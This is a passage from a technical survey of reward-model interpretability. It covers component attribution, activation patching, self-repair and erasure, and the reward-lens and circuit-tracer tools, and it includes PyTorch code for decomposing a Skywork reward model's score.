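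### How early neurons and late contributions fit together

An early neuron can detect length even if a late block makes the length-dependent contribution to the score. Suppose the residual stream has a width of 2, the reward direction is (1, 0), and there are no normalization layers. An early neuron writes one unit along (0, 1) for every hundred words. The last MLP block reads the second entry and adds half of it to the first.

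| | 300 words | 100 words | Difference in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early neuron writes | (0, 3) | (0, 1) | 0 |
| Last MLP block adds | (1.5, 0) | (0.5, 0) | 1.0 |

The last MLP block contributes the whole difference in score, and the lens stays at zero until the final layer. But if we fix the early neuron at 2 for both responses, both score 1.0. The neuron detects length, and the last block turns that signal into reward.

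A bias can also remain readable at the end of the network. *One Bias After Another* found directions for length, expressed uncertainty and answer position in the final vector, and reduced these biases by removing the vector's component along each direction. With p for a direction of length 1, the new vector is

    h_new = h − (p · h) p

If h is the vector after the final norm, removing the direction p from it lowers the score by exactly (p · h)(w_r · p), which is p's contribution. The contribution equals the causal effect at this point because no later layer can compensate for the removal. The method worked less well for sycophancy and for preferences about the style of particular language models, which a single direction did not capture.

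### Neurons for helpfulness and harmlessness

Tanwar and Atanasova found that the neurons most active on data for a reward model's goal were mostly in late layers. They trained 54 small reward models, using six GPT-2 and SmolLM2 networks with three random seeds for each of three goals: helpfulness, harmlessness, or both. In each model they selected the 10 percent of MLP neurons with the highest average activation on data for its goal.

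These neurons affect how the models score responses. Setting them to zero lowered the harmlessness models' accuracy on harmlessness tasks by 12 points and the helpfulness models' accuracy on helpfulness tasks by 7. About half of the neurons selected for either goal were selected for both. Random selections with the same number of neurons in each layer overlapped by 30 percent, so a good part of the overlap comes from the neurons being in the same layers.

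In models trained for both goals, the shared neurons mattered most. Removing them lowered accuracy by 10.0 points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 on helpfulness tasks, while removing the neurons specific to one goal lowered it by at most 1.2. The comparison somewhat favours the shared group, which is about twice as large as either of the others because the overlap is one half.

Tanwar and Atanasova then copied the shared neurons' activations from a helpfulness model, and separately from a harmlessness model, into a model trained for both. They scored each task +1 if the two copies changed accuracy in the same direction and −1 if in opposite directions. The average was −0.50 on harmlessness tasks, compared with +0.38 for random neurons, which suggests that the two goals conflict in these neurons. The average on helpfulness tasks was only −0.04, which is weak evidence of conflict.

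The contrast between early bias neurons and late helpfulness neurons may partly reflect how the two studies chose them. Multiplying a neuron's activations by ten also multiplies their average by ten, but doesn't change their rank correlation with length. Selecting by average activation therefore favours layers with large activations, just as ranking components by contribution favours blocks that write large vectors. The contrast may also reflect the properties themselves, since judging whether an answer is helpful probably takes much more processing than counting exclamation marks.

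### Are there circuits for particular preferences?

Liu (2025), in *Circuit-Aware Reward Training*, proposes that reward models have separate circuits for different kinds of preference, and that circuits for rare situations are unreliable because they receive little training. If a_i is the activation of circuit i, it counts as specialised for rare situations when

    average |a_i| on rare inputs − average |a_i| on common inputs > τ

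where τ is a chosen threshold. The proposed method looks for neurons that pass this kind of test, groups those that are active together, and uses activation patching to check that they affect the score. Developers could then create training examples that activate the weak circuits, or penalise circuits whose activations vary too much on rare inputs.

Nobody seems to have tested this proposal as of December 2026, and Liu's paper contains no experiments. In *Compression at a Cost*, Liu and Shukla study a different question about the internal features of reward models. They trained SAEs on either side of an information bottleneck, a layer that forces a reward model to discard some information. The bottleneck removed the spurious features they tracked but also weakened safety-related features, and standard reward models scored higher on average on RewardBench than those with the bottleneck.

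The shared top components in Skywork and the shared neurons in the small reward models are weak evidence against separate circuits, because both results concern common qualities such as helpfulness, and a single MLP block can contain many circuits. A direct test would remove the neurons selected for a set of rare preference situations and check whether the scores of rare pairs change much more than those of common pairs.

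## Does a part's share of the score predict what happens when the part is changed?

A component's contribution comes from an ordinary run of the model, so it doesn't show how later components would respond if that component's output changed. Activation patching measures this by running the model on one text, replacing a component's output with the same component's output from a run on another text, and letting the remaining layers recompute the score.

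A preference pair supplies both texts. Nadaf's library has three modes:

| Mode | Output taken from | Placed in the run on | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noising | Rejected response | Preferred response | Does the high score need this component? |
| Denoising | Preferred response | Rejected response | Can this component alone raise the low score? |
| Zero ablation | Zeros | Preferred response | What happens without the component? |

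For noising, the effect of component i is the fall in the preferred response's score:

    E_i = r(x, y⁺) − r( x, y⁺ with c_i taken from the run on y⁻ )

Dividing E_i by the original reward difference gives 1 when the swap removes the whole preference.

Noising and denoising the same component can give different results. Suppose components A and B each output 1 for the preferred response and 0 for the rejected one, and a later block returns twice the larger output. The preferred response then scores 2 and the rejected one scores 0. Noising A changes nothing because B still outputs 1, but denoising A raises the rejected response's score to 2. If the later block instead returns twice the smaller output, noising A lowers the preferred response's score to 0, and denoising A has no effect.

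### The reward-lens result

Nadaf compared the contributions of each model's 64 attention and MLP blocks with their noising effects, using the first preference pair for each of three qualities. The table gives the rank correlation between the absolute sizes of the contributions and the noising effects, with p-values in parentheses.

| Quality | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 (0.0002) | −0.282 (0.024) |
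| Correctness | −0.255 (0.042) | +0.125 (0.325) |
| Safety | −0.067 (0.598) | +0.075 (0.556) |
| Mean | −0.256 | −0.027 |

On the Skywork helpfulness pair, the last MLP block had the largest contribution (5.60), but patching the late MLP blocks with large contributions had almost no effect. The largest effects came from patching the MLP blocks in layers 1 and 2 (30.31 and 11.53) and the attention block in layer 1 (6.09). On the correctness pair, the largest effects came from the attention blocks in layers 12, 10 and 15 (15.75, 13.94 and 13.03).

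Nadaf concludes that attribution is useful for exploration but can't replace patching for causal claims. The proposed explanation is that parallel paths compensate when a late MLP block is removed, whereas nothing later in the network can make up for the loss of an early layer.

### Why compensation can't explain the last MLP block

Only the final norm and the reward head come after the last MLP block, so no other block can compensate for a change to it.

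The paper defines the patching effect as the change in the last vector's projection onto w_r. Let m and m′ be the last MLP block's outputs at the last token for the preferred and rejected responses. Swapping them changes the projection by

    w_r · h_last − w_r · (h_last − m + m′) = w_r · (m − m′)

The right-hand side is the block's contribution to the reward difference. If that contribution is 5.60, the effect should also be 5.60. (Nadaf does not specify whether 5.60 refers to the difference or to the preferred response alone. In the second case, a small effect could mean that the block contributed about as much to the rejected response.)

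The final norm could hide the effect if the library measured the model's actual score instead of the projection. Under Rushing and Nanda's formula for the final norm, a loss of 5.60 points would leave a positive score r unchanged only if the norm's scale fell by a fraction 5.60/r, which is 56 percent for a score of 10. Swapping one block's output between two responses to the same prompt is unlikely to shorten the last vector that much.

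A more likely explanation is that the swap never reached the last token. Two responses usually differ in length, and according to the paper's appendix, the library copies activations only at positions that exist in both texts. Suppose the preferred text has 30 tokens and the rejected one has 27. The swap replaces the block's output at positions 1 to 27, but the reward head reads position 30. An MLP block works on each position separately, so swapping the last block's output at earlier positions cannot change the score.

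The paper calls this part the shared prefix, which could also mean only the tokens that are identical in both texts. The large effects elsewhere suggest that the library copies activations over the shared length, because activations at the identical tokens are the same in both runs and swapping them would have no effect for any component.

This explanation is an inference from the paper's description, but it is easy to test. If it is right, both blocks in layer 32 should have exactly zero effect whenever the preferred text is longer. Blocks in layers 30 and 31 could still affect the score, but only through the one or two attention blocks after them. Patching effects would therefore tend to shrink with depth because of the method, while contributions grow with depth because late blocks write larger vectors. These opposite trends could produce a negative correlation.

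### Why an effect of 30 points is suspicious

The average reward difference for Skywork's helpfulness pairs was 6.4 points. A swap that made the model treat the preferred response exactly like the rejected one would remove only that difference. An effect of 30.31 is almost five times as large. This pair's difference may be above average, since its three largest contributions add up to 8.41, but it is unlikely to be close to 30.

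The swap probably gave the later layers an incoherent input. Because the two responses contain different words, token 20 might be "Canberra" in one and "the" in the other. If the first MLP block's output is swapped, the stream at that position contains the embedding of "Canberra" plus the block's output for "the". *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) describes the first MLP block of GPT-2 Small as an extended embedding. If Skywork's first block plays a similar role, the swap mixes two unrelated words at many positions in the response.

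Even with responses of equal length, the test would compare a block's contribution, which covers only what the block writes at the last token, with the effect of a swap that replaces the block's output at every shared position. An early block can affect the score a lot through what it writes at the word "Canberra", and none of that counts towards its contribution.

The statistics are also limited because, as Nadaf warns, each correlation comes from a single pair. The p-values treat the 64 blocks as independent observations, although neighbouring layers often behave alike, and they don't measure how the result would vary across pairs. The table's caption reports three negative correlations and two significant ones, but the table's values show four negative and three significant. Taking absolute values also hides errors of sign, because a block that contributes +2 and has an effect of −2 counts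 as a perfect match.

The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how well a part's contribution to a reward model's score predicts the effect of changing that part. There is stronger evidence that contributions and effects differ in language models.

### The gap in language models

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, compared the two measures in a 7-billion-parameter language model from the Chinchilla family. They prompted the model for facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played, and computed each block's contribution to the score of the most likely next token. Then they replaced the block's output at the last position with outputs from 15 other prompts and measured the change in that score.

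The two measures correlated poorly except in the late layers. McGrath and colleagues had expected the effect of replacement to be at least as large as the contribution, because replacement might also disrupt later blocks. For most prompts and layers the effect was smaller, because later blocks changed their outputs in ways that counteracted the replacement.

The better agreement in late layers differs from the reward-lens result, where the last MLP blocks showed some of the largest disagreements. McGrath and colleagues patched only the last token, so their swaps always reached the position that determines the output.

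They explain the disagreement with a distinction from causal analysis. A component's direct effect is the change in the score when only the final step receives the component's new output. Its total effect also includes how the later blocks respond. Contributions measure the direct effect of replacing a component's output with zero while the norm's scale is held fixed, whereas activation patching measures total effects. A first-layer MLP block probably has a small direct effect and a very large indirect effect through later blocks.

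A part's direct and total effects can also be close. *Successor Heads* (2023) studies an attention head that continues series such as "Monday, Tuesday" and argues that most of its effect is direct. Continuing a series accounted for 33 percent of the head's behaviour when measured by direct effect and 30 percent when measured by total effect.

### Self-repair and erasure

Self-repair is the part of a removed component's direct effect that the rest of the network restores. Rushing and Nanda define it as

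    self-repair = change in score − change in direct effect

If an attention head adds 0.5 to the score but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up the other 0.3. This compensation is called self-repair. Researchers found it in many later layers across several language models, but the amount varied a lot from token to token, even for the same head. Sometimes self-repair exceeded the head's direct effect, so the model did better without the head.

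The final norm causes some of this by rescaling the vector after a part is removed. Rushing and Nanda estimate that it restores about 30 percent of a head's direct effect on average, but they treat this figure as a rough guide because they had to cap some extreme individual percentages.

Another cause is erasure, in which a later component removes part of what an earlier one wrote. Suppose an early head adds 1.0 to the score and a later MLP block subtracts 0.7 in response to the head's output. Removing the head also removes the block's response, so the score falls by only 0.3. Component attribution correctly lists +1.0 and −0.7, but the head's +1.0 overstates how much the score would fall without it.

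In the last MLP block of several language models, a small number of neurons accounted for much of the repair. In Llama-7B, the neuron that compensated most for one head made up for at least 10 percent of that head's direct effect in over 40 percent of cases. But the neurons responsible for repair often differed from prompt to prompt. For a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most important for repair on more than 16 percent of tokens.

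Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, traced erasure in a four-layer language model. One head in the first layer wrote a vector to the residual stream, and six heads in the third layer removed a median of 91 percent of it. After the third layer's attention block, 12 percent of the vector remained. When the researchers hid the first head's output from the value inputs of the six heads, 91 percent remained, so the six heads were responding to what the first head had written.

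As a result, the contributions were misleading. On random text, the first head's contribution and the erasing heads' response to it were correlated at −0.70. On a prompt containing "either on the top or on the", the first head appeared to favour "bottom" over "top". But when Janiak and colleagues replaced the head's input with unrelated text, its contribution stayed about the same, so the contribution couldn't have come from the prompt. In a reward model, comparing two responses would remove this error, apart from the difference in the final norm's scale, if the head wrote the same vector for both. The error would remain if the head wrote different vectors and later heads erased them.

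### Do backup components switch on after a removal?

Self-repair might come from backup components that become active only when something is missing, or from components that always work against the one that was removed. A single removal can't distinguish these two explanations, so Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) changed activations gradually in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*. They tested four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, including Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on judging whether statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner worded the same except for the fact in question.

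In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the verdict. The researchers set these core neurons to

    a(λ) = midpoint + λ · (half the difference between the two statements' activations)

At λ = 1 a core neuron has its normal activation, and at λ = −1 it has the activation from the opposite statement. They then measured how much each later component supported the verdict. A backup component should contribute a constant amount until λ falls below some threshold, but most contributions followed a straight line:

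    E(λ) = own + γ · λ

Here "own" is the part that doesn't depend on the core neurons. A component with a negative γ opposes them even in a normal run. In Llama, one such neuron's contribution rose from −0.10 to +0.25 as λ fell from 1 to well below −1. Of the 81 later components tested, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at λ = 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at λ = ±0.5 with R² between 0.65 and 0.91.

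These results suggest that much of what looks like repair comes from removing a signal that other components were already opposing. The evidence comes from one task, and Ahmad and colleagues selected components whose outputs promote or suppress words for truth or falsity, so the proportion of opposing components may differ elsewhere. They attribute at most 4.5 percent of the compensation they checked to the final norm, far less than the 30 percent Rushing and Nanda reported. This may be because changing one or two neurons between nearly identical prompts affects the length of the final vector much less than replacing a whole head's output does.

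The scale λ also shows why zero-ablation results are hard to compare across components. If a neuron's activation is 3 for one response and 1 for the other, the midpoint is 2 and half the difference is 1, so setting the neuron to zero corresponds to λ = −2, well past the other response's value. If the activations are 3 and −1, zero corresponds to λ = −0.5, short of the other response's value. A ranking by zero ablation therefore depends partly on how far each component's activation is from zero.

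### Activations the model never normally produces

Patching can combine activations that are each normal but never occur together. Suppose a layer's normal activations all lie within a circle of radius 1. Both (1, 0) and (0, 1) are normal, but patching the second entry of (0, 1) into (1, 0) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves that such combinations can occur for almost any shape of the normal region. It also reports unusual activations after three common interventions in real language models, including replacing activations with SAE reconstructions.

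Grant and colleagues call an unusual activation harmless if later layers ignore the direction in which it has moved, so that the output stays the same. They call it pernicious if it switches on a pathway that normal inputs don't use. In one example, a small network gives inputs from class A scores of 0.25 or 0.5 and inputs from class B a score of 0. Adding the average difference between the classes to one of the B inputs raises its score to 0.5, but the entire increase comes through a unit that is inactive for every natural input in the example. The higher score therefore doesn't show that the network uses this difference to recognise class A.

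They recommend reporting how far an intervention moves activations from normal ones and repeating it in different contexts, because a change that does nothing in one context can alter the output in another. Nadaf cites their paper as showing that a non-trivial fraction of large patching effects are spurious, but the paper's examples of pernicious changes are all artificial, and it does not estimate how common such changes are in real models.

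The reward-lens library includes a check based on this work. It measures how far a patched activation is from the average normal one, using the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much activations usually vary in each direction. It flags distances above 2, which seems far too low a threshold. For normally distributed activations with 4,096 entries, the typical distance is about √4096 = 64, so the check would flag nearly all natural activations as well. It then labels a flagged change pernicious if the effect is at least 10 percent of the original reward difference, so almost any component that really affects the score would get this label. A threshold based on the distances of new, unmodified activations would be better.

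### Estimating effects without patching every component

Patching all 64 blocks takes about 30 minutes per pair on one A100 GPU, according to Nadaf. Attribution patching, which Nanda described in *Attribution Patching* (2022), estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass. For noising on two responses with matching positions, the estimate is

    E_i ≈ Σ_t ( c_i,t(y⁺) − c_i,t(y⁻) ) · ∇_i,t r

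where c_i,t is the component's output at position t and ∇_i,t r is the gradient of the preferred response's score with respect to it. Unlike a contribution, the estimate includes routes through later blocks and outputs at earlier tokens.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues replace the gradient with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation and call the result relevance patching (RelP). Their version lets the attention weights vary, unlike the one Arora and colleagues used for neuron graphs.

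They compared both estimates with real patching on eight language models. The 100 prompt pairs came from a task in which the model must name the person receiving an object, as in "Then, Anna and Tom went to the park. Tom gave a book to". The two prompts in each pair differ only in which name has which role. The table shows each estimate's correlation with real patching for four of the models.

| Output and estimate | GPT-2 Small | GPT-2 Large | Gemma2-2B | Qwen2-7B |
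|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stream, gradient | 0.753 | 0.740 | 0.391 | 0.230 |
| Stream, RelP | 0.968 | 0.853 | 0.769 | 0.549 |
| Attention, gradient | 0.979 | 0.461 | 0.942 | 0.395 |
| Attention, RelP | 0.962 | 0.965 | 0.956 | 0.569 |
| MLP, gradient | 0.195 | 0.006 | 0.910 | 0.471 |
| MLP, RelP | 0.992 | 0.956 | 0.952 | 0.622 |

RelP was more accurate than the plain gradient in 23 of the 24 comparisons across all eight models. The plain gradient did especially badly on MLP outputs in the GPT-2 models. But RelP's correlations were only 0.55 to 0.62 for Qwen2-7B, the model closest in size to the Skywork reward model. They were 0.92 to 0.98 for the much smaller Qwen2-0.5B, so RelP's accuracy may fall as models grow.

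These are also Pearson correlations, which a few large values can dominate. On ArmoRM's correctness pair, for example, Nadaf found a Pearson correlation of 0.42 between contributions and effects but a rank correlation of only 0.125. For an 8-billion-parameter reward model, RelP seems more useful for choosing which components to patch than as a replacement for patching.

### A better test for reward models

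A better test would use pairs of responses that have the same length and differ in only a few tokens. Every position would then have a counterpart, so swaps would reach the last token and wouldn't mix unrelated words. The example on the library's package page is close to this, with "2+2 equals 4." preferred over "2+2 equals 5." The test should include only pairs that the model ranks correctly, as in the study by Ahmad and colleagues.

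Effects at the last token should be separate from effects at earlier ones:

| Swap the block's output at | Later blocks and final norm | Expected relation to contributions |
|---|---|---|
| The last token | Held fixed | Equal to the contribution to the projection difference at that scale |
| The last token | Free to respond | Similar unless later blocks or the norm respond strongly |
| Earlier response tokens | Free to respond | None required |

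The swap with everything held fixed checks the code, since any mismatch means the software is measuring something else. The difference between the two last-token swaps shows how much later blocks and the norm respond. Freezing only the norm would separate those two causes, and Rushing and Nanda recommend freezing it rather than letting it rescale the score. The swap at earlier tokens should show where the model processes the edited word. The first MLP block would probably have a large effect at the "4" or "5" and hardly any at the last token.

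Controls would show whether an effect depends on the particular edit. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) uses two controls when patching attention heads at specific positions. One patches in activations from a prompt that follows the same rule but contains different random tokens, and the other patches the same number of randomly chosen heads. A similar test on a reward model could patch in activations from an unrelated arithmetic answer and also patch random blocks from the same layers.

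The test should compare signed values, calculate a correlation for each pair and estimate uncertainty by resampling pairs rather than blocks. It should also compare blocks at similar depths, so that a general trend across layers can't explain the correlation. At 30 minutes per pair, patching 200 pairs once would take 100 GPU hours for each model. Patching only the blocks that RelP ranks highest, plus a random sample of the others, would take less time.

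Short, aligned edits can't test everything a reward model judges. Changing a number tests correctness well, but testing length or organisation requires edits that shift the positions of tokens. Researchers could still swap activations at the final end marker, which both responses share, but they would have no clear way to match the earlier tokens.

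## Which software does this, and what do its functions take and return?

Most attribution software other than reward-lens is designed for models with a vocabulary matrix. Nadaf chose not to build on TransformerLens, a widely used library for studying the insides of language models, partly for that reason and partly because its functions return results indexed by token, and a single reward has no token to index.

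Gradient methods need the least adapting because they can start from any single number the model outputs. The *Quickstart* for LXT, the AttnLRP library, starts the backward pass at one output of a BERT classifier, and it can start at a reward in the same way. With autolrp, another package for layer-wise relevance propagation, the user wraps the input and runs the model unmodified. Captum, a general library for PyTorch models, computes integrated gradients for any function that returns one number per text.

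Graph tools need more work to use with a reward model. *LM Transparency Tool* (Tufanov, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) traces the blocks and attention links that contribute most to each vector in the residual stream, then labels them by projecting onto the vocabulary. For a reward model, the labels would be missing, and the graph would show contributions to the last vector rather than the score. A block that added a large vector orthogonal to the reward direction could therefore rank highly. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) provides software for the transcoder graphs described earlier, which do start from a chosen output.

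| Tool | What it attributes to | Main call | Output | Accepts a scalar head? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| reward-lens | Attention and MLP blocks | `attribute_single(prompt, response)` | One contribution per block | Yes |
| LXT | Tokens | `monkey_patch(modeling_llama)`, then `backward()` | Gradients to multiply by the embeddings | Yes |
| autolrp | Input entries | `autolrp.tensor(x)`, then `.lrp()` on an output | `x.relevance`, the same shape as the input | Should, since it starts from any one output |
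| Captum | Tokens | `LayerIntegratedGradients(f, layer).attribute(ids, baselines)` | Contributions and, on request, the error in their sum | Yes, if `f` returns the score |
| circuit-tracer | Tokens, features and error terms | `attribute(model, prompt)` | A `Graph` with a matrix of edges | Only after changes to loading and target |
| LM Transparency Tool | Blocks, heads and neurons | `build_full_graph(model, threshold)` | A graph of important connections | No |
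| TransformerLens | Whatever the user computes | `run_with_cache(tokens)` | Token scores and activations | No |
| nnsight | Whatever the user computes | `with model.trace(text):` | Any activation the user saves | Yes |

RewardBench's code also includes a per-token display, which takes a reward model and a text and shows a score after each token. It scores successively longer prefixes of the text, so it has the same weakness as prefix differences.

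### reward-lens

Version 1.0.0 was the current release of reward-lens in June 2026, and there seems to be no later one. In the table, `rm` is the object that the first call returns, and the times are for one pair on an A100 GPU with the Skywork model.

| Call | What it returns | Time |
|---|---|---|
| `RewardModel.from_pretrained(name)` | The wrapped model, with `reward_direction`, `reward_bias`, `d_model`, `n_layers`, `n_heads` and `d_head` | |
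| `rm.forward_with_cache(prompt, response, cache_full_sequences=False)` | An `ActivationCache` with the stream after each layer, each block's output and the last token's position | |
| `RewardLens(rm).trace(prompt, preferred, dispreferred)` | A `RewardLensResult` with `layers`, `reward_lens_preferred`, `reward_lens_dispreferred`, `differential`, `marginal_contributions`, `crystallization_layer` and the two scores | 5 seconds |
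| `RewardLens(rm).trace_single(prompt, response)` | The same type of result for one response | |
| `ComponentAttribution(rm).attribute(prompt, preferred, dispreferred)` | A `ComponentResult` with `component_names`, `component_types`, `layer_indices`, `contributions_preferred`, `contributions_dispreferred`, their differences and the two total scores | 10 seconds |
| `ComponentAttribution(rm).attribute_single(prompt, response)` | The same type of result for one response | |
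| `ActivationPatcher(rm).patch_all_components(prompt, preferred, dispreferred, mode="noising")` | A `PatchingResult` with the same component fields, `patch_effects`, `original_differential` and `normalized_effects` | 30 minutes |

The other two values of `mode` are `"denoising"` and `"zero"`. Patching seems to take longer than it needs to. Nadaf counts two forward passes per component, or 128 for 64 blocks, so a 30-minute run averages 14 seconds per pass. The reward lens takes 2.5 seconds per pass on the same model, so most of the 30 minutes may go to something other than running the network, such as copying activations to the CPU. The package page recommends a GPU with at least 16 GB of memory for the lens and component attribution, but the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model take up nearly all of that in 16-bit precision.

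An adapter tells the library where to find the layers and the reward head in each family of models.

| Adapter | Layers | Reward head |
|---|---|---|
| `LlamaAdapter`, `MistralAdapter`, `Gemma2Adapter` | `model.model.layers` | `model.score` |
| `ArmoRMAdapter` | `model.model.layers` | The average of the 19 objectives' rows, with the full matrix from `per_objective_directions` |
| `GenericAdapter` | Searches for common names | Searches for `score`, `classifier`, `v_head` or `reward_head` |

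Nadaf estimates that a new adapter takes about fifty lines of code. The text describes ten methods to implement, but the accompanying list has eleven. If `GenericAdapter` finds none of the usual names for the head, it uses the last linear layer in a sequence of layers. This could go wrong without an error message if the head has its own hidden layer. The last linear layer then takes the hidden units as input instead of the residual stream, so projecting the stream onto its weights gives a meaningless result. Nadaf says the library can't handle nonlinear heads, and users should check for one before relying on automatic detection.

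The wrapper runs the model in PyTorch's inference mode, which does not record gradients, so computing token contributions with a backward pass requires loading the underlying model separately. By default, the cache keeps only the last token's activations. Setting `cache_full_sequences=True` keeps the block outputs at every position, but not the attention weights needed to split a block's output by source position.

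The package page shows sample output from the library's test for reward hacking, in which the Skywork model appears to favour longer, more confident and more heavily formatted responses. Nadaf's paper reports negative effects for all three, so the sample probably only illustrates the output format.

### circuit-tracer

The circuit-tracer library needs a language model and a set of transcoders for its MLP blocks:

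    model = ReplacementModel.from_pretrained("google/gemma-2-2b", "gemma")
    graph = attribute(model, "The capital of France is")

By default, `attribute` explains the ten most likely next tokens, or fewer if a smaller number already accounts for 95 percent of the probability. Hanna and colleagues also allow other functions of the token scores as targets, such as the difference between two scores. The PyPI page for circuit-tracer lists a class called `CustomTarget` and a demonstration notebook for targets that are "specific logits or directions", and a reward head is one such direction.

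Version 0.5.0 of the PyPI package comes from a fork by the GitHub account Caerii, not from the original developers. According to Anthropic, Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski developed the original as Anthropic Fellows. Their paper links to a repository under safety-research, while the fork's citation links to one under decoderesearch. Hanna and colleagues recommend installing from GitHub, and users who do so should check that their copy includes `CustomTarget`.

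Loading a reward model is harder than setting the target, because the default version of `ReplacementModel` is built on TransformerLens and needs a vocabulary matrix. A possible workaround is to load the original language model and copy the reward model's layers into it, leaving the vocabulary matrix unused. An alternative backend built on nnsight supports more models but is slower and needs more memory. Palit and colleagues' published code for starting a graph from a probe's direction could be useful to build on.

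The available transcoders also limit the choice of model. The PyPI page lists sets for Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B, GPT-OSS 20B and several sizes of Qwen 3 and Gemma 3, but none for Llama 3.1 8B, the base of the Skywork example. GRM, the 2-billion-parameter reward model built on Gemma 2, would be a better first candidate. One of the library's demonstrations applies transcoders from the base version of Gemma 2 to the instruction-tuned version. The size of the error terms would indicate whether the transcoders also fit after preference training.

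### One response from start to finish

The following steps use PyTorch and version 4.46 of Hugging Face's transformers library, the version Nadaf used. They don't use reward-lens because its projections leave out the final norm. The variable `chat` holds the prompt "What is the capital of Australia?" and the response "Canberra." in the list format that the tokenizer's chat template takes.

**Format the chat and record the score**

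    import torch
    from transformers import AutoModelForSequenceClassification, AutoTokenizer

    name = "Skywork/Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2"
    tokenizer = AutoTokenizer.from_pretrained(name)
    rm = AutoModelForSequenceClassification.from_pretrained(
        name, num_labels=1, torch_dtype=torch.float32,
        attn_implementation="eager").to("cuda").eval()
    rm.requires_grad_(False)

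    ids = tokenizer.apply_chat_template(chat, return_tensors="pt").to("cuda")
    score = rm(ids).logits.item()

The "eager" setting makes the model return its attention weights. Storing the model's weights in full 32-bit precision takes about 30 GB but makes the later checks much more precise. Nadaf used bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which neighbouring values between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so the contributions could add up to a tenth of a point or more above or below a score of 18 even with no mistake in the method.

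It helps to decode `ids` and read the result before going further. Two opening markers usually mean that the template added one and the tokenizer added another. Some templates also insert a system message with dates, and its tokens receive contributions like any others.

If a text's score changes when it is scored in a batch, the likely cause is padding. The reward-lens code finds the last token by counting the real tokens, which works only if the padding comes after the text. If a 20-token text were padded on the left to 30 positions, the code would read the text's tenth token instead of its last. A tokenizer that uses the same token for padding and the end of a turn can cause a similar error.

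**Cache the activations**

    def save(store, label):
        def hook(module, args, out):
            store[label] = next(iter(out)) if isinstance(out, tuple) else out
        return hook

    parts, values, final = {}, {}, {}
    hooks = [rm.model.embed_tokens.register_forward_hook(save(parts, "embedding")),
             rm.model.norm.register_forward_hook(
                 lambda module, args, out: final.update(h=args))]
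    for n, layer in enumerate(rm.model.layers, start=1):
        hooks += [
            layer.self_attn.register_forward_hook(save(parts, f"attention {n}")),
            layer.self_attn.v_proj.register_forward_hook(save(values, n)),
            layer.mlp.register_forward_hook(save(parts, f"MLP {n}"))]

    out = rm(ids, output_attentions=True)
    for hook in hooks:
        hook.remove()

A hook is a function that PyTorch calls whenever a given module runs. The hooks save the 65 component outputs, the value vectors that attention copies between positions, and the residual stream just before the final norm.

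**Split by component and check the sum**

    (h,) = final["h"]
    h = h[:, -1]
    rho = (h.pow(2).mean() + rm.config.rms_norm_eps).sqrt()
    g = rm.model.norm.weight * rm.score.weight.squeeze() / rho
    C = {label: (x[:, -1] @ g).item() for label, x in parts.items()}
    print(score, sum(C.values()))

The vector `g` is the reward direction with the final norm's gains and scale folded in. The two printed numbers should agree to at least three decimal places. If they don't, the pattern of the error narrows down the cause:

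| Error in the sum | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Too large or small by a factor equal to `rho` | The final norm's scale is missing |
| No constant factor, and different for each response | The gains are missing, or a hook saved the wrong vector |
| The same number of points for every response | The head has a bias |
| Small, and disappears in 32-bit precision | Rounding |

Adding up the saved vectors at the last token and comparing the sum with `h` helps separate a hook error from a problem with the head. The sum matches `h` only if the hooks have saved everything that enters the stream. With the code above, this comparison would fail for a Gemma 2 model. Gemma 2 applies a further norm to each block's output before adding it to the stream, so the hooks have to go on those norms. It also multiplies the embeddings by a constant, and its final norm uses one plus the stored weight as the gain.

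**Split an attention block by source position**

    def by_source(n):
        attn = rm.model.layers[n - 1].self_attn
        heads, size = rm.config.num_attention_heads, attn.head_dim
        v = values[n].view(ids.size(-1), -1, size)
        v = v.repeat_interleave(heads // v.size(1), dim=1)
        g_heads = (g @ attn.o_proj.weight).view(heads, size)
        weights = out.attentions[n - 1].squeeze()[:, -1]
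        return weights.T * (v * g_heads).sum(-1)

    print(C["attention 31"], by_source(31).sum().item())

The function returns a table with one row per source position and one column per head. The entries should sum to the attention block's contribution. In Llama 3.1, every four heads share one set of value vectors, and a mismatch often means the code has paired heads with the wrong set. If the model's output matrix has a bias, the sum will differ from the block's contribution by the bias's contribution.

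**Propagate the score to the tokens and check again**

    def freeze_norm(norm, args, out):
        (x,) = args
        scale = (x.pow(2).mean(-1, keepdim=True) + norm.variance_epsilon).sqrt()
        return norm.weight * x / scale.detach()

    for label, module in rm.named_modules():
        if label.endswith("norm"):
            module.register_forward_hook(freeze_norm)
        elif label.endswith(("q_proj", "k_proj", "gate_proj")):
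            module.register_forward_hook(lambda module, args, out: out.detach())

    e = rm.model.embed_tokens(ids).requires_grad_()
    frozen = rm(inputs_embeds=e).logits.squeeze()
    frozen.backward()
    tokens = (e.grad * e).sum(-1).squeeze().detach()
    print(score, frozen.item(), tokens.sum().item())

This frozen pass detaches the queries, keys and gate projection, so the attention weights and MLP gates are constants in the backward pass. All three printed numbers should agree.

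If the second number differs from the first, either the new hooks have changed the forward computation or the model is taking the score from a different position. The position can change when the model receives embeddings instead of token IDs, because it then can't detect padding and uses the last position.

If only the third number is wrong, part of the network is still nonlinear in the backward pass or has a bias. If the total is close to zero, the final norm's scale is probably not frozen. With a reward model built on Qwen 2, there will be a gap even when the code is correct, because Qwen 2 adds biases to its value vectors.

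Summing the contributions separately for the prompt, the response and the template's markers is useful before plotting the result, and a large share for the markers is not an error.

**Use AttnLRP instead**

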